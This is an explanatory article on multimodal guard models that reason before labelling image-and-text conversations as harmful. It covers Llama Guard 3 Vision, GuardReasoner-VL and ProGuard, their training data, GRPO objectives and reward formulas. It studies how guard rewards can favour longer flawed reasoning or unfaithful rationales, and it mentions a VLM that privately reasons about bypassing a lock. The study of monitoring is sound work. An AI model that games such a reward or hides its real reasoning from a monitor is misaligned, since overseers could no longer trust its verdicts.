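# Multimodal guard models that reason before giving a safety verdict

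## What is a reasoning guard for images and text?

A reasoning guard is a language model that checks the inputs and outputs of a separate AI model and writes out its reasoning before classifying them as harmful or unharmful. Early versions handled only text. Since 2025, researchers have built versions that also take images, so the guard can check conversations in which a user sends a photograph and asks about it.

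### The guard and the model it protects

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Chen, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLMGuard-R1* that adding vision erodes the safety training a VLM inherits from its underlying language model, because images carry threats that text-only safety measures miss. An operator can retrain the VLM to refuse harmful requests. The operator can also add a guard model, a separate model that classifies the VLM's inputs or outputs as harmful or not and leaves the VLM unchanged.

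Retraining a model for safety can reduce its creativity, helpfulness and reasoning ability, a loss that Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) call the "alignment tax" in *GuardReasoner-VL*. Chen and colleagues add that good human feedback is expensive and hard to get, and that retraining is too slow when an operator's safety needs keep changing. By contrast, an operator can replace or update a guard without changing the main product. Still, guards mostly supplement safety training. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, a paper from Meta, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) recommend using both, so that an attacker has to get past the guard as well as the VLM's own protections.

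The guard can check the user's prompt before it reaches the VLM, the VLM's response, or both. Checking the prompt can stop a request before the VLM answers it, but the prompt gives the guard less information. Chi and colleagues give the example of a photo of several objects with the question "how do I buy this". Whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means, which is often unclear from the prompt but usually clear from the response. On Meta's internal test, their guard caught 62% of harmful prompts and 92% of harmful responses.

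### The moderation task

Liu and colleagues define the task for GuardReasoner-VL as follows. A user sends a prompt *X*, which is a text, an image or a pair of the two. The VLM returns a response *S*. The guard *G* takes both and gives up to two labels, each either harmful or unharmful:

$$(\hat{Y}_{\text{prompt}}, \hat{Y}_{\text{response}}) = G(X, S)$$

Researchers call the two judgements prompt harmfulness and response harmfulness. If there is no response yet, only the prompt label applies. The labels can differ, as when a user asks for help with a burglary, which is harmful, and the VLM refuses, which is not.

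In compositional harm, an image and a text are harmful together though neither is harmful alone, so a text filter or an image filter cannot detect the harm by itself. Chen and colleagues describe the sentence "I want to embrace the new world" next to a photo looking down from a rooftop. The words are cheerful and the photo is an ordinary city view, but together they may suggest suicide.

A reasoning guard performs the same task with one more output, the chain *R*, which is the reasoning text it generates before the verdict:

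$$(R, \hat{Y}_{\text{prompt}}, \hat{Y}_{\text{response}}) = G_{\text{reasoner}}(X, S)$$

The order matters because of how language models produce text. They generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Writing *Y* for the two labels together, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

$$P(R, Y \mid X, S) = P(R \mid X, S)\; P(Y \mid X, S, R)$$

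A reasoning guard writes intermediate steps before giving its label, a technique known as chain of thought. The label depends on these steps as well as the input, so they can change the verdict, for better or worse. A label-only guard predicts the label directly from the input.

### One question through two guards

Suppose a user photographs a bottle of ibuprofen, a human painkiller that can poison dogs, and asks how many tablets a dog may have. The VLM replies with a number. Neither the question nor the photo contains anything harmful, and the user probably means well. If the bottle held tablets from a vet, the same question and the same kind of answer might be fine.

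Llama Guard 3 Vision is a label-only guard. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories (the taxonomy), an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation with its image, and a description of the required output format. The taxonomy has 13 categories, which run from violent crimes to false information about elections. The output is the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. For the dog owner's question a sensible output would be:

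> safe

A second run, on the VLM's answer, might give:

> unsafe
> S6

S6 is the code for "Specialized Advice", which covers medical advice and any claim that a dangerous object or activity is safe. A human moderator who sees this output learns only the category. The guard may have flagged this answer because of the ibuprofen, or it may flag every answer that mentions a dose.

GuardReasoner-VL handles both judgements in one run. Its instruction describes the two tasks, tells the model to think step by step, and asks it to keep the reasoning consistent with the labels. The model puts its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and its labels between a pair of "result" tags. With the tags left out, an output for the dog owner could look like this:

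> The user asks how many tablets a dog may have. The photo shows a bottle of ibuprofen, a painkiller for people. The user seems to want to help the animal, so the request is not harmful. The assistant names a number of tablets. Ibuprofen can poison dogs, and an owner who follows this answer could badly hurt the pet. The response is harmful.
>
> Request: unharmful
> Response: harmful

These outputs are made up to show the two formats. The longer one gives the moderator something to check against the photo. It also shows how an error could spread. If the chain misidentified the drug as a vitamin, the later steps could follow sensibly and still end in the wrong label. The chain, or part of it, serves as a rationale when people treat it as an explanation of the verdict.

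### How researchers score a guard

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

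If 20 of 100 inputs are harmful and a guard flags 16 inputs, 12 of them harmful, its precision is 12/16, or 0.75, and its recall is 12/20, or 0.60. Its F1 is 0.67. The other 4 flagged inputs are among the 80 harmless ones, so its false-positive rate is 5%.

F1 is usually the main score reported in this field, with harmful as the positive class, but it depends heavily on the share of harmful inputs in the test set. If half of the 100 inputs were harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 as the guard above, even though its false-positive rate would be 100%. F1 is therefore a poor measure of how often a guard would wrongly flag requests from ordinary users, most of which are harmless.

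### From labels to written reasons

Developers of these guards have repeatedly used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce outputs that its developers supply. For a reasoning guard, those outputs can include written explanations as well as labels. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a reward rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

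Meta published Llama Guard 3 Vision in November 2024 to extend its text-only Llama Guard series to conversations about images. Chi and colleagues built it by supervised fine-tuning of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model. They trained it on 22,500 prompt-image pairs for checking prompts and 40,034 examples with responses for checking responses. The guard supports one image at a time and works best in English, and Meta advises against using it on images or text alone.

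Guards for text were the first to use written reasoning. In January 2025, *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write reasoning steps and then label the prompt, the response, and whether the response was a refusal. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) followed a month later and drew on psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. ThinkGuard gives its label first and a written critique afterwards, so it is closely related to reasoning guards but falls just outside the definition used here. An operator can stop it after the label to save computation. But the critique cannot change the label, so any gain in accuracy has to come from training on critiques.

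Reasoning guards for images and text followed in May 2025. GuardReasoner-VL combines SFT on written explanations with reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained *ShieldVLM* with SFT alone, specifically to detect compositional harm, which they call "multimodal implicit toxicity". ShieldVLM checks prompts, dialogues and standalone posts like those on social media. It takes a list of safety guidelines as input and outputs an analysis, then a label, then the category of harm. Both teams started from open models in the Qwen2.5-VL family.

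The same design has since spread to video and audio. *OmniGuard* (December 2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) both claim to present the first reasoning guard for text, images, video and audio.

VLMGuard-R1 and GuardTrace-VL have similar names but do different jobs. VLMGuard-R1 reasons about the image and the text to rewrite the user's prompt into a safer one, which it passes to the VLM with the original image. It gives no verdict. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that inspects another model's reasoning along with the question and the answer. It can catch, for example, a VLM that works out in its reasoning how to bypass the lock on an electrical distribution box and then advises the user to call a professional.

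### What reasoning is supposed to add

The case for reasoning guards goes back to the GuardReasoner paper, in which Liu and colleagues criticized label-only guards for limited accuracy, a lack of explanations, and trouble with new types of harm. Later papers largely repeat these criticisms and present reasoning as a way to address each one.

On accuracy, Cui and colleagues argue that compositional harm lies in the relation between image and text, so a guard should analyse that relation explicitly. This is plausible in the dog example, where the right verdict depends on the drug in the photo, the animal in the question and the number in the answer, and a reasoning chain lets the model combine them in writing. However, a label-only guard receives the same inputs and could in principle learn to combine them without writing anything down. The argument is a reason to expect a gain in accuracy,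 but it doesn't provide an estimate of its size.

Zhu and colleagues argue that when a detector returns only a score, human moderators cannot verify why it flagged an input. A reasoning chain gives moderators reasons to examine and could help users appeal a block. Its value depends on whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

Of the promised benefits of reasoning, generalization is the least closely tied to reasoning itself. Liu and colleagues argue that label-only guards depend on harm categories fixed in advance, while a guard that reasons can recognise harms outside any list. GuardReasoner-VL's instruction contains no taxonomy at all. But whether a guard uses a taxonomy is a separate design choice from whether it writes out its reasoning. A label-only guard could also answer harmful or unharmful without a list, and ShieldVLM reasons with one. Llama Guard 3 Vision's categories are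 not entirely fixed either, since the taxonomy is part of its input. During training, Chi and colleagues randomly dropped categories that an example did not violate, so that the model would learn to apply only the listed categories. *RSafe* (2025), which presents another text-only reasoning guard, makes the more cautious claim that reasoning is "expected" to help with adversarial inputs and emerging categories of harm.

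## How is a guard trained to explain first and rule second?

GuardReasoner-VL is a useful example because Liu and colleagues published its prompts, formulas and training settings. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, an open model, first by supervised fine-tuning on written explanations and then by reinforcement learning. The preprint later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, with an abstract that describes the same corpus, training stages and headline result.

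### The corpus

The training corpus holds 123,096 samples and 631,795 reasoning steps. Just over half of the samples contain only text.

| Input | Samples | Share | Reasoning steps | Steps per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 63,799 | 52% | 353,440 | 5.54 |
| Image | 13,267 | 11% | 57,322 | 4.32 |
| Text and image | 46,030 | 37% | 221,033 | 4.80 |
| All | 123,096 | 100% | 631,795 | 5.13 |

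Liu and colleagues took the inputs and labels from existing datasets. The text comes from four collections of prompts and chatbot answers, which they cut by half to balance the types of input. The images come from five collections that include unsafe pictures, hateful memes and harmful objects. The researchers trained on 80% of these images and kept the rest as a test set. The text-image pairs, in which a user sends a picture and a separate message, all come from one dataset, SPA-VL, also cut by half. Some of the image samples may also involve harm that depends on both words and picture, because memes contain text.

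None of these datasets included the explanations the method needs, so Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write them. In the prompt, they described the two judgements and asked for step-by-step thinking in which each step is "the smallest unit". They then gave GPT-4o the correct labels for the request and the response, and told it to reach the same result. The prompt ends with "Do not include ground truth in the response."

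For the dog owner's question about ibuprofen, GPT-4o would receive the photo, the question, the VLM's answer, and labels marking the request unharmful and the response harmful. It would then write about five steps that end in those two labels. The finished chain would read as an argument from evidence to verdict, although GPT-4o had the verdict before it wrote the first step.

Zhu and colleagues kept this approach for GuardReasoner-Omni in 2026. Their teachers (the models that write explanations for a smaller student model to learn from) are newer but still receive the correct labels. The main addition is a three-round check in which a language model audits the reasoning chains and revises those it finds faulty.

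### What an explanation of a known answer can teach

Giving the teacher the label means that every sample gets a reasoning chain that ends in the correct verdict. In an earlier toxic-content detector, described in *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023), the teacher predicts the label itself. The student always learns from the label, but it learns from the teacher's rationale only when the prediction is correct. Each rationale it sees therefore comes from a case the teacher classified correctly without help, but it gets no explanations for the cases the teacher got wrong. Those cases are likely to include many of the ambiguous inputs for which people want a reasoning guard.

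A reasoning chain written to fit a known label can still teach the student model a format and a routine, such as describing the image, stating what the user seems to want, and then examining the response. The student can also learn facts from the chain, such as that ibuprofen poisons dogs. This is true even if GPT-4o knew the label when it wrote the chain, and knowing the label may have helped GPT-4o look for the relevant fact.

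The chains are less useful for learning to reach a verdict when none is given. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, call this "post-hoc rationalization". A teacher that sees the answer justifies it instead of deriving it, and the student learns to do the same without having the answer. A guard's label is a single word, and they expect the problem to be worst with short answers, because the teacher then has no intermediate steps to follow and makes up a derivation that reaches the required result.

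Ma and colleagues' experiments are only indirect evidence about guards. They trained small text models on science, tool use, biology and mathematics by having a teacher score the student's own output token by token. When the teacher saw the correct answer, the student's science score rose only from 29.3% to 30.3%. But they attribute this result to the teacher's predictions being nearly the same as the student's, which would leave little to learn with or without rationalization. Liu and colleagues did not compare chains written with the label against chains written without it, so the size of the effect on GuardReasoner-VL is unknown.

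Because GPT-4o is given the label, it has to argue for that label even when the source dataset is wrong, and the resulting chain may look as convincing as any other. A teacher without the label might have disagreed, which would have given the developers a reason to check the sample. The instruction also doesn't require the case against a correct label. On a borderline input, where a careful moderator would weigh both readings, the student may be trained on an argument for only one.

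### Supervised fine-tuning

In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce the chain and the labels. Let *Q* be the guard's instruction, *X* the prompt, *S* the response, *R* the chain, *Y* the two correct labels, *D* the corpus and *θ* the model's parameters. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,S,R,Y)\sim D}\;\log P_\theta(R, Y \mid Q, X, S)$$

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to GPT-4o's chain followed by the correct labels. This probability is the product of one factor for the chain and one for the labels, so the loss for a single sample is the sum of a chain term and a label term.

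The reasoning chain usually has a few hundred tokens and the labels only a few, so most of the loss comes from predicting GPT-4o's wording. The loss on the labels is also easy to reduce, because during this stage they always follow a chain that already argues for them, and the model can predict them from its conclusion.

The trained guard therefore has to judge the input as it writes the chain, whereas GPT-4o had the label before it started writing. The guard may lean towards a verdict early, perhaps at a phrase like "the user seems to want". If it leans the wrong way, the final label is likely to be wrong too, because the guard has learned from more than 120,000 examples to give labels that agree with the chain. This account follows from the loss and the data, but Liu and colleagues did not test it directly.

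*SCOTT* (2023), which describes an earlier way to train small models on a larger model's rationales, also puts the rationale before the answer so that it can affect the decision, though this order doesn't guarantee that it will.

Training on rationales can also change a model in ways that don't depend on writing them out before the label. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) compared models trained with rationales before the label, after the label, or not at all. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the study measured how early in the stack the correct label became likely. In 80% of correct outputs, that label's probability passed 0.6 by about layer 32 in models trained with the rationale after the label, layer 39 with the rationale before it, and layer 44 without any rationale. A rationale written after the label can't influence that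 answer, so fine-tuning on rationales may teach a guard to classify as well as to explain.

Liu and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters in this stage, making three passes over the corpus with 192 samples per update, or about 1,900 updates in total.

### Selecting the hard cases

Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model over the whole corpus four times, with random sampling so that its answers could vary. They kept only the examples it got wrong all four times.

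If the model has a probability *p* of judging a sample correctly on one try, the sample survives this filter with probability (1 − *p*)⁴. That is 66% when *p* is 10%, 6% when *p* is 50%, and 0.01% when *p* is 90%. Training therefore concentrates on inputs that the model almost always misjudges.

Some of those inputs will be hard, and others may have the wrong label. A guard that judges a mislabelled sample correctly will be marked wrong all four times, so the filter tends to collect labelling errors too.

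The filter also creates a problem for the training method, which learns by comparing several outputs for the same input. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, notes that most attempts at a hard sample score zero, so comparing them teaches the model little. Liu and colleagues partly compensate by drawing 16 outputs per input during training, with more randomness than in the filter. Suppose the model succeeds on a sample 5% of the time, and the extra randomness doesn't change that rate. The filter has an 81% chance of keeping the sample, and if it does, there is a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success falls to 15%.

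Zhu and colleagues filter the training data for GuardReasoner-Omni differently, keeping a sample only if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. This removes inputs the model always gets right, as well as inputs it always gets wrong, which may be impossible or mislabelled. The remaining samples therefore lie close to the model's current boundary between harmful and harmless.

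### Joining two samples into one

Liu and colleagues also made new samples by joining random pairs of hard ones. They concatenate the two texts, merge the two images into one, and set the new label by a fixed rule:

$$Y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \text{unharmful} & \text{if } Y_1 = Y_2 = \text{unharmful} \\ \text{harmful} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The joined samples make up 20% of the roughly 12,000 reinforcement learning samples, or about 2,400. They are meant to teach the guard to find harmful content inside mostly harmless content, such as one dangerous request buried among ordinary ones.

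This is a different skill from detecting compositional harm. The rule labels a joined sample unharmful whenever both original samples are harmless. Suppose one harmless sample pairs the sentence "I want to embrace the new world" with a picture of a sunrise, and another pairs a photo looking down from a rooftop with the question "Which city is this?" Joining them puts the sentence alongside the rooftop photo, a combination that may suggest suicide, but the rule still labels the result unharmful. Random pairing will seldom produce such a case, but when it does, the guard learns from a wrong label. The guard can learn about compositional harm from the joined data only through original pairs that already contained it and were labeled harmful.

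The rule also raises the share of harmful samples. If half of the hard samples are harmful, three quarters of the random pairs will be, because a pair is harmless only if both samples are. The guard could then learn to treat any merged image as a sign of harm. Testing it on ordinary collages and long harmless messages would show whether it has learned this shortcut.

### Group relative policy optimization

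Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell whether a reward is good for a given input. A score that would be poor on an easy question may be excellent on a hard one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an earlier method, trains an additional model, called a critic, to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, it comes from DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. The model produces a group of *G* outputs for the same input, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. If output *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

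$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage applies to the entire output, so every step of a chain gets the same credit or blame, even if only one of the steps was wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all outputs are correct or nearly all are incorrect, a trade-off that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also points out. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. If 8 of 16 outputs are correct, each correct output has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9. This helps on difficult samples because it strongly reinforces the rare correct output. On a mislabelled sample,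 however, it gives the same strong reinforcement to a rare output that matches the wrong label.

Liu and colleagues print the training objective as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(K_i,\; \text{clip}(K_i,\, 1-B_s,\, 1+B_s)\big)\, A_i\right]$$

$$K_i = \frac{P_\theta(R_i, \hat{Y}_i \mid Q, X, S)}{P_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(R_i, \hat{Y}_i \mid Q, X, S)}$$

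The ratio *Kᵢ* is the probability of an output under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. It is 1 at the start, and a value of 1.1 means the output has become 10% more likely. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − *B* and 1 + *B*. When *B* is 0.2, a good output brings no further benefit once it is 20% more likely, which prevents a single batch from changing the model too much.

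The usual form of the objective, which Zhu and colleagues print for GuardReasoner-Omni, multiplies by the advantage before taking the minimum. The order matters only for bad outputs. The usual form stops lowering a bad output's probability once the ratio falls below 1 − *B*. The version that Liu and colleagues print keeps lowering it past that point, but stops doing so when the ratio is above 1 + *B*. They do not mention this change, so it may be a notation error.

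Standard GRPO adds a penalty, the KL divergence, that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Liu and colleagues drop this penalty to give the model more freedom, and Zhu and colleagues restore it.

Their other change is to shrink the clip range over the course of training. At step *s* of *s*ₜₒₜₐₗ, with a starting value *ε* of 0.2, the range is

$$B_s = \epsilon \prod_{i=1}^{s} \frac{s_{\text{total}} - i}{s_{\text{total}}}$$

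Liu and colleagues describe the effect as exploration in the early stages and more stable, fine-grained updates later. The formula shrinks the range very fast because each step multiplies the remaining range by a smaller fraction. In a 100-step run, the range is about 0.113 after 10 steps, 0.021 after 20 and 0.001 after 30, while a straight-line decline would leave 0.18, 0.16 and 0.14. If the code follows the printed formula, the exploratory stage ends after about a fifth of the training.

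The range is even more restrictive because *Kᵢ* covers the whole output. If each of 200 tokens becomes only 0.1% more likely, the whole output becomes 22% more likely, which exceeds even the starting range. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives a common form of GRPO that uses a separate ratio for each token. With that form, the same range would allow much larger changes to the output. Zhu and colleagues keep the whole-output ratio but use a fixed range.

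### A reward that depends on length

The reward starts from a safety score, which gives half a point for each correct label:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}} \times (0.5\, r_{\text{prompt}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{response}})$$

Here *r*-prompt and *r*-response are 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The format term is 1 if the reasoning chain and the labels are inside the right tags and 0 otherwise, so an output in the wrong format scores 0. A guard that flags both the dog owner's question and the dangerous answer gets 0.5, because only the answer is harmful.

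Liu and colleagues then bring in the length of the chain:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{safety}} - 1}{\min(\ell, \beta)^2}$$

The length *ℓ* is scaled from 0 to 1, and any length beyond the cap *β* makes no difference. The cap is 1 in the main version of the guard and 1/6 in a more efficient version called Eco.

| Length of the chain | Both labels right, either cap | One right, cap 1 | None right, cap 1 | One right, cap 1/6 | None right, cap 1/6 |
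|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −8 | −16 | −18 | −36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −18 | −36 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −18 | −36 |

A fully correct output gets a reward of 0, the highest possible, however long its reasoning chain is. An output with a mistake gets a negative reward, which moves closer to 0 as the chain grows. Liu and colleagues intend this to encourage a failing model to improve its accuracy by reasoning for longer.

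The reward, however, increases with length whether or not accuracy improves. With a cap of 1, an output with both labels wrong and a full-length chain scores −1, higher than the −2 for an output with one label right and a chain half as long. A cap of 1/6 prevents this reversal for all chains longer than a sixth of the scale, because differences in their length no longer affect the reward.

Suppose GRPO applies these rewards to a group of four outputs. One is fully right, and the other three each have only one label right, two with a chain of length 0.5 and one with a chain of length 0.25. With a cap of 1, the rewards are 0, −2, −2 and −8, which have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3.

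| Output | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 0 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| One right, length 0.5 | −2 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| One right, length 0.5 | −2 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| One right, length 0.25 | −8 | −1.67 | −0.58 |

These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner*. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training objective, notes that implementations differ on this. Dividing by one less than the group size would shrink all the advantages by the same factor without changing their signs.

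The two middle outputs contain an error, but training makes them more likely because the short output lowers the average reward enough to give these longer outputs a positive advantage. If the reward were the plain safety score, all three flawed outputs would have a negative advantage.

Length matters even more when no output in the group is fully right, which the strict filter makes common. If four outputs all have one label right, and two of their chains have length 0.5 and two have length 0.25, the longer pair has an advantage of 1 and the shorter pair has −1, so the model learns only to write more. Under the cap of 1/6, all four outputs would have the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

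Liu and colleagues observed that the 7-billion-parameter guard's outputs grew longer and its reward rose during training. The Eco version's outputs grew slightly and then levelled off. The rising reward doesn't by itself show that the longer chains were more accurate, because the formula rewards added length on every flawed output. GRPO may also have contributed to the growth, as earlier work cited in *OR Else* found that standard GRPO can favour longer responses.

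Zhu and colleagues reversed the role of length in GuardReasoner-Omni. Their reward is the safety score minus a penalty for exceeding a target length. The penalty applies only when both labels are right, so an output with a wrong label gains nothing by being longer. They penalize excess length because, they say, reasoning models often add redundant text after reaching the correct solution.

Neither reward depends on what the chain says, so a false explanation that leads to the right labels scores as well as a true one. For example, a chain that mistakes the ibuprofen for another drug that is dangerous to dogs still gets the full score if the request and the response are labeled correctly. Reinforcement learning corrects one weakness of the fine-tuning data, because the model now has to write its chain without knowing the label, and chains that lead to wrong labels score lower.

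### What the ablations found

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation in which they removed one component of the reinforcement learning stage at a time: the joined samples, the shrinking clip range or the length term in the reward. They trained each version at both model sizes and measured F1 on prompt harmfulness and response harmfulness. They report that each component contributes to performance and that the full combination does best. They also compared fine-tuning with and without written reasoning, and the version with reasoning did better.

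The results agree across two model sizes and two tasks, which is some evidence that the components help on the benchmarks, but weaker evidence for the reasons Liu and colleagues give. The joined samples might help because the guard learns to find hidden harm, because they add variety, or because they raise the share of harmful examples and make the guard more likely to flag messages. F1 alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the false-positive rate on ordinary long messages would help distinguish them.

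The benefit of the shrinking clip range might come from exploring early, as intended. But the printed formula shrinks the range so fast that the benefit might instead come from making only very small changes for the rest of training. Training a version with a small fixed range would distinguish the two explanations. Liu and colleagues also describe no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much F1 varies between trainings of the same version.

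Liu and colleagues did not ablate several of their training choices. They did not train a version that keeps the KL penalty, or one that selects hard cases by a milder rule than four failures out of four. In their comparison of fine-tuning with and without reasoning, GPT-4o wrote all the reasoning chains after being given the labels, so the comparison cannot show whether chains from a teacher that had to reach the verdict without the label would have worked better or worse.

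## Can a guard learn to reason without being shown explanations?

GuardReasoner-VL learned to reason from explanations that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct labels. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard without any written explanations. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, one of the two base models used for GuardReasoner-VL, and trained it only by reinforcement learning, using GRPO, as DeepSeek had done with its language model R1-Zero. They argue that imitating a teacher narrows the range of reasoning a model tries, and often makes its reasoning wordy when reinforcement learning follows.

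ProGuard starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which can already write out steps when prompted, and instructs it to think before answering. Reinforcement learning then makes some of the resulting chains of reasoning more likely than others. The experiment therefore tests only whether a guard needs explanations of moderation decisions, not whether a model can learn to reason without being taught.

### Balanced data and voted labels

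Yu and colleagues collected 29,070 text samples, 30,000 text-image samples and 27,954 image-only samples, about a third of the data each. Image-only samples made up only 11% of GuardReasoner-VL's corpus. To see whether balance matters, they trained guards on four sets of 60,000 samples, one evenly divided and three with only 10,000 samples of one type. The guard trained on few image-only samples almost completely failed to separate harmful images from harmless ones. A shortage of text or text-image samples did less damage.

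The harmful requests in the text-image samples come from BeaverTails-V, a dataset in which every request counts as harmful, so Yu and colleagues took harmless pairs from LLaVA-CC3M-Pretrain, a general dataset for training VLMs. A guard could therefore learn to tell the two datasets apart by style, without working out whether an image and a text combine into something harmful. This shortcut would be less useful if the harmless pairs resembled the harmful ones, such as a photo of a knife with a question about carving a roast.

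The taxonomy has 11 categories and 28 subcategories, which range from copyright violations to sexual exposure. It covers harms that appear mostly in text, such as fraud, and harms that appear mostly in pictures, such as nudity. The source datasets already marked samples as harmful or harmless but did not use these categories, so the researchers had AI models categorize the harmful samples. Three language models voted on each text sample, and three VLMs voted on each sample with an image. The researchers kept a sample if at least two of the three models agreed.

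| Input | Samples kept | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 92.8% | 0.70 |
| Text and image | 93.3% | 0.69 |
| Image | 92.8% | 0.68 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. People who checked 300 samples agreed with the vote more than 90% of the time. The vote also removed the roughly 7% of samples on which all three models disagreed. Many of those probably fit two categories or none, so the guard is trained on fewer such cases, and the test sets Yu and colleagues built from the same data also omit them.

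### A taxonomy that changes with every sample

ProGuard receives its taxonomy as part of its instruction, and the training procedure alters that taxonomy for each sample in three ways:

- **Depth.** The list shows either the broad categories alone or the subcategories as well.
- **Order.** The codes are shuffled, so "Financial Crime" may be C6 in one sample and C3 in the next. The guard has to read the descriptions because it cannot memorize the codes.
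- **Removal.** Some categories disappear at random.

Llama Guard 3 Vision's training also dropped categories from the list, but only those that an example did not violate. ProGuard's training can drop the correct category. The guard, which is instructed not to "force-fit into an unrelated category", then has to report that no listed category fits and name the risk in about four words.

### The reward, part by part

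The reward adds up to three scores:

$$r = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}} \times (r_{\text{request}} + r_{\text{response}} + r_{\text{category}})$$

An output in the wrong format gets 0. The request and response scores are each 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and an image on its own has no response to score. The category score is 0 for a harmless sample. For a harmful sample, the guard gets 0.5 for correctly judging whether the right category is on the list. It gets another 0.5 for the correct code if the category is listed, or up to 0.5 for the name it writes if the category is missing.

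To grade a name, Yu and colleagues use a separate model that converts phrases into vectors and measures how similar they are. They compare the guard's name with a bank of synonyms that they wrote by hand for each category. For animal abuse, the bank includes "Cruelty to Animals" and "Animal Mistreatment Content". If *s* is the similarity to the closest synonym, the printed formula, with its thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6 filled in, is

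$$r_{\text{name}} = \max\left\{\frac{s - 0.7}{0.6},\; \frac{s - 0.6}{0.8},\; 0\right\}$$

This formula does not match Yu and colleagues' description, which applies the 0.7 threshold to the maximum similarity and the 0.6 threshold to the mean similarity across all the synonyms. In the printed formula, both fractions reach 0.5 when *s* is 1, and the fraction with the 0.6 threshold is larger at any lower similarity, so the 0.7 threshold never affects the reward. The looser threshold is meant to give credit for a rough guess, which the guard can then refine. Yu and colleagues probably meant the second fraction to use the mean.

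Suppose the input is a photo of a starving dog on a short chain. The correct verdict is "harmful", under "Animal Abuse", but the training procedure has removed that subcategory. The guard describes the dog's condition and names the risk "Neglect of Pets". In this invented example, that name has a similarity of 0.84 to the closest synonym and 0.72 on average.

| Output | Label | Listed or not | Name | Total |
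|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unlisted, "Neglect of Pets" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Harmful, unlisted, "Offensive Content" (closest similarity 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Harmful, listed under "Violent and Property Crime" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Unharmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second fraction used the mean, "Neglect of Pets" would earn 0.23 for its name and 1.73 in total. The four outputs would rank the same, so GRPO would still favour the same answer. The two versions differ more on vague names. The printed formula gives a small reward to a name whose closest similarity is 0.65, but the described one gives it nothing unless its average similarity is above 0.6.

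To check the name score against human opinion, Yu and colleagues showed experts 30 pairs of names for each category and asked which name in each pair fitted better. The scores in each pair differed by more than 0.1. The experts agreed with the score more than 80% of the time in every category, which supports using it to rank names, at least when the scores clearly differ.

As with GuardReasoner-VL, the reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning chain. One of ProGuard's published outputs is for a photo of a hand holding a knife close to another hand. The chain describes a risk of "accidental injury", but the guard then classifies the image as self-harm and suicide. If that category happened to be correct, the output would get the full reward, even though the reasoning describes a possible accident rather than self-harm.

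### Detecting and naming unlisted risks

To test the guard on missing categories, Yu and colleagues randomly removed half the categories from each taxonomy. They used seven test sets, three with their own taxonomy and four with taxonomies from other projects. The guard had to detect that a harmful input fell outside the remaining categories and then name the risk. They scored detection by F1 and naming with the name formula, rescaled to 0–100. They also tested how often a guard picked the right category from a list.

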